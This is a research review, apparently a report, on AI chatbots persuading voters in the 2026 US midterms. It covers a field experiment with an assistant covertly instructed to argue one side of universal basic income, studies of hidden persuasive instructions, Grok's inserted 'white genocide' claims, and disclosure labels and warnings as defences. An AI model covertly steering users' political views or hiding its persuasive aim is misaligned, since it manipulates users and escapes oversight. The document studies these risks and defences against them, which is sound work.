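The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and voice, much like ChatGPT or Claude. Two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, generated the replies. The researchers recruited 4,423 participants by emailing 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to use the service for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get to know and trust it.

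In early August, researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against their view of UBI when the subject fitted | Unrelated topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |
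| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Argued openly against their view of UBI |

The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The hidden instruction told the assistant to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it came up naturally. People in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

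After eight weeks, opinions in the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued, compared with the other two groups, which had both used the ordinary assistant until then. The 95% range runs from almost zero to 0.069. One overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion changed support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the overt conversation by 21 points.

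### The effect on people who heard the argument

Many people in the stealth group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned UBI to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention, though UBI came up in only about 3.4% of its conversations.

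The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect on the people the argument reached, the researchers divided it by the increase in the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side:

effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The published figure is 0.068 because the researchers divided the unrounded numbers. They used 51 percentage points instead of the 60% who had seen any mention of UBI because the assistant did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned the policy. When told to oppose UBI, for instance, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who never heard the assigned argument.

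The overt conversation had more than ten times the effect of stealth persuasion. A factor of about two arises because the stealth argument reached only part of the group, and its effect on the people it reached was twice its effect on the whole group. The overt conversation still had five times the effect that the stealth argument had on the people it reached.

The models could persuade people about UBI. In a separate survey experiment, a single conversation moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The assistant in the field experiment probably persuaded less because its argument was so short. Its sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. This fits the laboratory finding that an AI's advantage comes largely from how much information it provides.

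The effect may also have faded before the final survey. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation suited to raising UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the week before it. These groups depended on how people used the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. A pilot on the same service gives better evidence of fading. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which told half of them that social media was good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The difference in opinion between the two groups was 0.17 SD at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, too small to detect, after about nine weeks.

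### More exposure without a larger effect

Some participants talked about jobs and money much more than others, which gave the assistant more chances to raise UBI. To predict who they would be, the researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on. The third of participants with the most predicted chances later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

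Velez and colleagues take this as further evidence that a brief mention persuades very little, however often it is repeated. But exposure differed by only about one conversation. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, one more would add about 0.03 SD, and the experiment was too small to detect that. People who often discuss the economy may also have firmer views about it. The result can't show what would happen if an assistant raised a subject every day for years.

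### What participants noticed

Even this restrained persuasion was slightly noticeable. On a five-point scale, people in the stealth group agreed 0.13 points more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points more that it felt biased. Their willingness to recommend it was 0.13 points lower, and their willingness to keep using it was 0.14 points lower. In the overt conversation, people's sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them rose by 1.55 SD, compared with 0.13 SD for stealth persuasion.

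The researchers conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because users would be more likely to notice and leave if its assistant raised politics more often or argued harder. This is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence that the company would lose much business. The stealth group trusted the assistant about as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. A company might accept a slight fall in users' enthusiasm if it cared enough about the political result.

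### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. UBI is not closely identified with either party, so participants had less reason to resist than they would over abortion or a presidential candidate. The researchers also paid people to keep talking and added features that steered them towards economics. Economic problems came up much more than other political subjects, accounting for 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

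Other features of the experiment may have made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade or make it favour certain sources in web searches. Participants had known the assistant for only a month before the persuasion began, and they had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive information. The experiment also covered only one policy. A company could instead tilt answers slightly to the left or right on every subject, which would create many more chances to persuade but also give outside auditors more evidence.

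### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

An assistant has its best opportunity to persuade when users ask about politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in late September. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a study by outside researchers, uses Anthropic's data on conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day, 3 November. The table compares these with the service that Velez and colleagues built.

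| Source | Period in 2026 | What counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Systems | April and May | Politics and public records as the main subject | About 0.5% |
| Velez and colleagues | August and September | The midterm elections | 0.74% |
| Anthropic | Late September | Politics, policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
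| Anthropic | Late September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Anthropic | Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic | Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

Much of the difference between 0.5% and 5.75% comes from definitions, since the broad category includes academic research on policy and help with government services. The smallest figure, 0.01% of 250,000 conversations, is only about 25 conversations.

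These data have two main weaknesses. First, Claude answers a question about each conversation, and no person reads them. In an account of sharing its data with outside researchers, Anthropic explains that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories that are hard to catch. Second, Claude's users may not resemble those of more popular chatbots. In a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation, only about 50 to 90 respondents in each wave said they used Claude.

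Elections lead people to use AI more for politics. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. Between April and May, politics rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% of conversations in the states with May primaries and barely changed in the others. The rise was much larger by the general election. The share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. Two years earlier, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity was under 0.5% of all use of Anthropic's products, but reached just over 1% in the weeks before the vote.

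Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Campaign experiments suggest that voters are easiest to persuade in such contests, because they know little about the choices. An assistant answering a user's question could therefore affect a vote for a judge or ballot measure much more than a vote for president.

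### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular assistant has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of finding them by trying three methods. They advertised a chatbot through Facebook's parent company Meta, advertised it again with an offer of $1 for a conversation, and recruited people from Prolific, a paid survey website. They then compared the results with those of unskippable YouTube ads.

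| Method | Cost of each showing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the first column divided by the effect. A conversation that costs $2.39 and persuades 5 people in 100 costs about $48 per person persuaded. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the study puts the top of the chatbot range at $75. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who still supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants about five weeks later, which is not the same as a changed vote.

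The comparison depends mostly on the third column. In a survey experiment, a video and a chatbot each had a lasting effect of about 5 points. Chen and colleagues then assumed that in real life the chatbot would keep all of that effect and the advertisement only 1% of it. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they had asked about advertisements. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement to about $7. The two methods cost about the same if the advertisement keeps 2%.

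Field experiments on campaigns often find effects near zero, so 1% may be right. But a chatbot would probably also lose some of its effect outside a survey. People who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those on Prolific. Newer models had immediate effects of around 20 points on the same immigration question, compared with 13 in the original study. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost would fall by roughly a third, which would still leave chatbots far more expensive than $7. The study therefore does not show that chatbots are cheaper.

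The number of people willing to talk to a chatbot also limits how many it can persuade. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, or about one in 2,300 of those who saw it. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade around 5,500.

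### AI in the elections of 2025 and 2026

Voters' use of chatbots is the best documented use of AI in the midterms. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who asked AI to research their ballots and help them choose. David Rand, one of the researchers who tested AI on conspiracy beliefs, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum for a local school board election and asked AI which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics agreed with his reasoning, but he warned that AI tends to repeat users' biases back to them.

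Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. After France called a snap election in 2024, Anthropic found that Claude could not give the new dates because its training data ended before the announcement.

Velez and colleagues cite a July 2026 *New York Times* report that politicians have begun trying to change what chatbots say about them. A chatbot with web search bases its answer partly on the pages it finds, so a campaign can publish material designed for it to pick up. Marketers call this generative engine optimization. A campaign could use it to reach people while they are looking for information, without controlling the chatbot. No published experiment appears to have measured its effect on votes.

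Professional campaigners also use AI to speed up traditional tactics, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*. Much less is known about how many voters have talked to a campaign's own chatbot, or whether doing so changed their minds.

Synthetic media, meaning realistic audio, images or video made by AI, has appeared in several recent campaigns. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an advertisement with an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, speaking words he had given to a news outlet but never said on camera. The same month, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election a few days before the vote. She won with 63% of first-preference votes. The video may have cost her some votes, but it clearly did not decide the election. Hendrix (2026), in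 *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections*, notes that people were also using AI to create false election content before the midterms.

Covert influence operations have used AI to write posts. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a Russian-funded network that paid people to spread propaganda and encouraged them to write it with ChatGPT. The pro-European governing party kept its majority. Anthropic found that about five Claude conversations in its September sample, or 0.002%, broke its election rules. This is weak evidence about organised operations, because they could run a model on their own computers, and that use would not appear in a company's data.

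People used AI in these cases, but no one has measured how many votes it changed in any of them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The review is evidence against a large effect, but an effect of half a percentage point could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary election result.

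### The argument over panic

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, accepts that AI can persuade people. In the magazine *Transformer* in September 2026, he argued that it is harder to get people's attention than to be persuasive, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence, for good or ill, for the foreseeable future.

The eight-week experiment, published two months later, largely supports his point about attention. Paid users of an assistant with hidden instructions rarely heard its argument, even on a subject the researchers had chosen because it would come up easily. The experiment supports his point about existing views less, because the overt conversation moved people by 21 points against their earlier opinion on UBI, though few of them probably held that opinion strongly.

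Writers who are more worried about AI persuasion emphasize its scale. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) argues that political actors can shape attitudes without detailed psychological profiles, by producing large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. Laboratory evidence supports his claims that information is persuasive and that profiling adds little. But people have limited time to read, which limits how much of the extra text can reach them.

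Growing use is a stronger reason for concern. McQue cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. The eight-week experiment ended on 28 September, before the surge in political questions around Election Day. People who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure on the morning of the vote have chosen to look into it, have little time to forget the answer and may hear no reply from the other side. Neither the stealth experiment nor the surveys tested persuasion in that situation.

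Small effects can also matter in close elections. If half of all voters used one assistant and it moved their support for a ballot measure by 1 percentage point, overall support would change by half a point. But the 1-point estimate for UBI could be due to chance, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon warns of a different danger, a steady erosion of trust in institutions. Romania shows that suspected manipulation can disrupt an election even when nobody knows how many votes it changed. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. Voters did not choose a president until May 2025. The court acted within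 its powers, and AI does not seem to have been central to the TikTok campaign, but the case is closer to political instability than any measured change in opinion.

### Control by a few companies

The difficulty of getting voters' attention protects them much less from a company that already has millions of users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the claims were out of place, and a subtler change might have lasted longer.

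AI companies also have political interests. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting congressional candidates who want safety rules for AI. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by billionaires, planned to spend $125 million to elect candidates who favour lighter regulation. These donations show that companies may care about the outcome of elections in which their products advise voters. The donations are open, and they are not evidence that any company has altered its chatbot's answers for political gain.

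When a candidate runs an advertisement, opponents can see it and answer it, and the two sides' efforts often cancel out. Hidden instructions to a chatbot lack this safeguard because opponents cannot answer arguments that appear only in private conversations. In German cities of the 1520s, readers could turn to a rival printer for pamphlets that one firm refused to print. Chatbot users can also switch to a competitor, but they would first have to suspect that something is wrong.

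Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly ask each chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. This should work well against a crude change like Grok's, but less well if a company altered answers only for certain users or only after a long conversation, since auditors would have to recreate those conditions to find the change. Companies already run some checks themselves. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company measures political bias in Claude, but a company that wanted to steer its users would have little reason to publish an unfavourable result.

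## How audiences resist persuasion

Audits of chatbots and censorship by early modern rulers both act on those who supply persuasion, but audiences also have their own defences. They can notice that someone is trying to influence them, compare a claim with what they already believe, argue back, or stop listening. Defensive adaptation means that an audience gets better at resisting persuasion over time. If people adapted quickly, persuasion by AI would become less effective as it became more common.

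### Noticing, checking, arguing and avoiding

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that earlier theories had left out what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their account, people develop this knowledge and use it to cope with advertising and selling. A shopper who learns that a salesman earns commission on the more expensive model will give less weight to his praise of it. This defence depends on information about the speaker, which the message may not contain.

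Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against accidental and deliberate misinformation. In Padilla Cruz's (2016) summary, these mechanisms check both how reliable the informer is and how believable the information is. Sperber and his co-authors consider dishonesty, which can arise when people's interests differ, a greater danger than incompetence. One of them, the psychologist Hugo Mercier, later argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad.

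People judge a message by its source's interests and by whether it fits what they already believe, and a persuasive chatbot can get past both checks. Users can't see who wrote its instructions, so it has no obvious interests. It also relies mostly on facts, and a fact about an unfamiliar policy may not contradict any of the user's beliefs. People therefore have the weakest defences on the subjects they know least about, which is also where campaigns have found voters easiest to persuade.

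Arguing back takes time and effort. In 1965 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told high-school students they would hear a talk against letting teenagers drive. Students warned ten minutes ahead resisted the talk more than those warned two minutes ahead, presumably because they had longer to think of objections. A chatbot that replies within a second with several hundred words gives users little time to prepare objections, though they can read at their own pace.

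Avoiding a message takes much less effort. Over 21 months, Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov randomly varied how many advertisements almost 35 million listeners heard on Pandora, an American music service. Those who heard more advertisements listened less, and more of them paid for the version without advertisements. People can avoid unwanted messages this way, but not messages that arrive inside a service they want to use.

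### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The simplest way to help audiences is to tell them when a machine is involved. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, discussed it for two to six exchanges with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers presented the conversation as campaign outreach and used the most effective instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which told the chatbot to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

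All participants talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about which notice they had seen. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the conversation, then a banner that stayed on the screen. A third group saw the same label with added text, which said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and was supposed to conceal its purpose. The text also named the policy the chatbot would support and quoted its instructions. Participants could not click past either card for ten seconds.

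| Notice | People | Average shift towards the policy, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

These are raw changes between the two ratings, and no group had a neutral conversation for comparison, so 12.6 points is not a clean estimate of the chatbot's effect. The researchers assigned the notices at random, so differences between groups do measure the notices' effects. After adjustment for initial opinions, the label's estimated effect on persuasion was 0.06 points (90% range −1.97 to 2.08). The label also had little or no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

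Of the participants shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but they learned very little from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% said they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the people shown no label also remembered seeing one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because labels on written messages have also failed when most readers did not know the source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They labeled it as written by an expert AI, as written by a human policy expert, or not at all. Without a label, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 scale points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared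 with no label (95% range −1.73 to 1.96).

The label called the AI an "expert", which may have offset any distrust, and the researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views. They also ran the study in 2024, when people had less experience with AI. Still, the simplest reading of both experiments is that people judge an argument mainly by its content, and that learning a machine wrote it gives them no particular reason to think it one-sided.

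Earlier research looked less consistent, partly because it measured different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, when the source was labeled as an AI. Gallegos and colleagues point out that such ratings don't necessarily predict changes of opinion. A study of 554 people did measure belief. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, it found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human.

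Labels work better on AI-generated images than on AI-written text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label on an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. A realistic image persuades people because it seems to record something that happened, and a label removes that reason for belief. A label does less to weaken a written argument about rent control, because the reasons in the argument are the same whoever wrote it.

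### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut its effect roughly in half, a reduction of 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% range 4.4 to 9.3). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. About 79% of the people shown the disclosure remembered it. In an exploratory analysis, the estimated reduction among people who took in the disclosure was about 8.6 points.

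The other answers fit Friestad and Wright's theory. On seven-point scales, people who saw the disclosure rated their awareness of an attempt to persuade them 0.71 points higher than people who saw only the label, and rated how much they had argued against it in their heads 0.49 points higher. Their messages support this, since 15.5% used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. Anger barely changed, which counts against the idea that people simply resented being told what to think. They also didn't leave early, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, although they were paid participants who had to complete two exchanges.

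The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that the chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose is more alarming than learning that it supports a policy. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to seem easily led. The researchers did not contact participants again, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted. The result also doesn't show that the disclosure made anyone better at judging the arguments, since it appears to have reduced the influence of the chatbot's true claims as well as its false ones.

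### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's rules for chatbots centre on the kind of label that made no difference in this experiment. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

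The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception for obvious cases to those with almost no doubt left, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. A chatbot open to the general public does not qualify. It therefore has to carry a notice, even though most of its users already know they are talking to an AI, as 98% of the unlabelled group did. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

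Such a notice is still useful for other purposes, such as helping a child who is talking to a lifelike avatar or someone who hears a realistic voice on the phone. The experiment shows only that it is a poor defence against persuasion by an ordinary text chatbot.

Some of the disclosures in the guidelines come closer to revealing intent. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should disclose who they are acting for. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings. Its examples include financial and health advice and AI companions, but not political campaigning. The Commission also warns that too many notices could cause "banner blindness", where people stop noticing them.

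Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A political party can therefore leave its AI-written campaign articles unlabelled if a staff member checks them and the party takes editorial responsibility. Such labels have little effect on persuasion, so the exemption may not matter much.

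Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they use personal data for targeting. Chatbots fall outside those rules. A campaign could misrepresent its chatbot's purpose, so a duty to disclose that purpose would need inspectors who could compare the notice with the chatbot's actual instructions. The duty would also do nothing about a hidden operator who ignores the law.

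### A general warning about AI

A warning that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty would be more useful against such people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, wrote a four-sentence warning of this kind. It explains that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. A school or a news site could give it without knowing anything about a particular chatbot.

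The researchers tested the warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals, and the warning reduced the shift in opinion by 1.8 scale points. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. When the warning also included the side the chatbot would take, the reduction was 3.5 points, which was not clearly better.

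Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (95% range 37 to 59%). They calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and type of argument, then pooled the percentages. When they pooled the reductions in points instead, the average was 2.1, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two averages weight the topics differently, so it is safer to say that warnings cut persuasion by between a quarter and a half.

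Participants read the warning just before the conversation, and the researchers did not test whether it still helped a week later. Longer training may produce more lasting habits. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, which reduced the odds that AI would persuade them. The exercise also raised their AI literacy scores, but neither those scores nor trust in AI predicted who resisted. The researchers cannot yet explain why the exercise seems to work.

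### Warnings of political bias

Telling people that a chatbot favours the other party also makes it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to correct one of these beliefs.

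Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans in this group read that he had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. They also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the party they opposed. The researchers used only genuine facts and pictures.

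Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the short warning and 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced the effect by 23% and 28%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% of those who received no warning fully reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who read the longer one. People who read the longer warning also wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

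DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a more neutral warning, which said that AI systems may still show some bias despite efforts to prevent it, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This group changed its views about as much as people who read no warning. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it worked, perhaps because it mentioned motives and manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's described an unintended flaw. The comparison is indirect and the experiments used different topics, but the difference fits Sperber's point that people guard more against others' interests than against their mistakes.

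### Inoculation

Inoculation goes further than a warning by giving people practice at resisting persuasion. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He had people read weak attacks on beliefs they had never heard questioned, such as the value of brushing their teeth after meals, along with replies to those attacks. These readers later resisted a stronger attack better than people who had read only arguments in favour of the belief.

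Recent versions of psychological inoculation teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as false choices and scapegoating, so that the protection applies to many subjects. In the best-known field test, published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked viewers to identify a technique. Viewers did about 5% better than people who had not seen them. The result shows that the method can reach large numbers of people in ordinary life, but not that people who recognise a technique in a quiz will resist it in an argument.

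The protection fades unless people refresh it. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported experiments with *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread misinformation themselves. The effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly, but was no longer detectable after two months without those tests. In a larger set of experiments in 2025, with 11,759 participants, texts and videos could remain effective for a month, while the game's effect faded faster. Reminders made the protection last longer, apparently by helping people remember what they had learned.

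Some of the measured benefit of games that teach people to spot misinformation may come from making players more suspicious of all news. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments on these games in 2023 and concluded that players had become more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true news from false.

This training is also poorly matched to persuasive AI, because the games and videos mostly teach people to spot emotional language and bad reasoning, while chatbots persuade mainly with facts. Someone who has learned to distrust scare stories may see nothing wrong with a polite message full of statistics. Training people to resist chatbots would have to teach them to ask what the other side would say, which is harder than spotting a trick.

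### Learning without help

Online advertising gives the clearest long record of an audience losing interest. In 1994 AT&T ran one of the first banner advertisements, on the website HotWired, and about 44% of viewers reportedly clicked on it. Within about a decade, typical click rates were below 1%. By 1998 researchers had coined "banner blindness" after seeing people miss large, bright banners while searching a page.

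The fall in banner clicks does not prove that people learned to resist persuasion. The first banners were a novelty, early web users were unusually curious, and advertisers later filled pages with banners that few people had any reason to click. People may also have begun to overlook banners without becoming harder to persuade with the ones they read.

Advertising seems to have become less effective at raising sales. In 2011 Raj Sethuraman, Gerard Tellis and Richard Briesch combined 751 estimates of how sales respond to advertising. On average, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.12% in the short run, compared with 0.22% in a similar review from 1984. They also found a decline over time within their own data. Audiences may have become more sceptical, but the decline could also reflect more competing advertisements and better research methods.

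Researchers need to change the message to distinguish learning from fatigue. People who are tired of an advertisement may respond to a new one, or to the same one after a break, but people who have learned that advertisements are rarely useful will ignore new ones too.

In 2015, Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google published a test of whether search users learn to ignore advertisements. They changed the number or quality of the advertisements shown to randomly chosen users for weeks or months, then showed everyone the same advertisements again. Users who had seen the worse selection still clicked less, so they had learned to ignore advertisements in general. Users who had seen fewer and better ones clicked more. People can therefore adapt within months when they see the same kind of message every day and can easily tell whether it was useful. They also become less resistant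 when quality improves.

Political persuasion gives people far less feedback than advertising does. Someone who clicks on a bad advertisement finds out at once, but a voter who accepts a one-sided argument about trade policy may never learn what it left out. People learned to ignore banner ads because the ads annoyed them. A helpful chatbot doesn't give them that reason, and they may enjoy the conversation and feel better informed afterward.

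Nobody has followed the same people through years of contact with persuasive AI, but the experiments so far show little sign that people quickly learn to resist it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found effects of 10 to 21 points, and in July 2026 the unlabelled chatbot still produced a shift of 12.6. The later study used a newer model and a different comparison, so the figures could hide some increase in resistance, but British participants had clearly not become immune, even though almost all of them could recognise an AI.

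### The price of distrust

An audience can protect itself completely by believing nothing, but it then also rejects true information. A reader who dismissed every claim the chatbots made in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would reject about four accurate claims for each inaccurate one.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows this drawback directly, because the chatbot was correcting misconceptions and warned participants kept more of theirs. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards (by 0.10 SD) and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 SD). The researchers could make the same chatbot look biased to the left or to the right by choosing which facts about it to mention, so the resistance depended more on what people heard about the chatbot than on what it said.

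Orchinik and Rand's warning seems to have been more selective. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance. That is encouraging, but general trust in AI differs from willingness to accept a true argument, and they did not test the warning on a chatbot correcting a falsehood.

Labels and campaigns against misinformation can have a similar drawback. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that these labels make people doubt headlines even when they are true or written by humans, because readers assume that AI wrote them entirely. Earlier research found that when fact-checkers label only some false stories, people find the unlabeled false ones more believable. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced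 belief in true claims as well as false ones.

General suspicion also helps people deny real evidence. Once everyone knows that fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of a rally that thousands of people had attended.

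Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used real scandals and invented denials to test how more than 15,000 Americans react when politicians call true stories misinformation. Politicians who did this kept more support than those who did not respond if people had only read about the scandal, but the tactic largely failed if people had seen a video of it. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became common, so video evidence may now be less effective against false denials.

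Defences also protect some people better than others. Some people lack the background knowledge to notice what an argument has left out, and a fifth of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did not remember a prominent disclosure they had seen minutes earlier. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, older people reacted more negatively to an AI label than to a human one, while education and experience with AI made no clear difference. Older readers might therefore be safer from AI propaganda but also more likely to reject accurate information from an AI. Warnings from schools or careful companies will not reach the users of a chatbot built to deceive.

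### Persuaders adapt too

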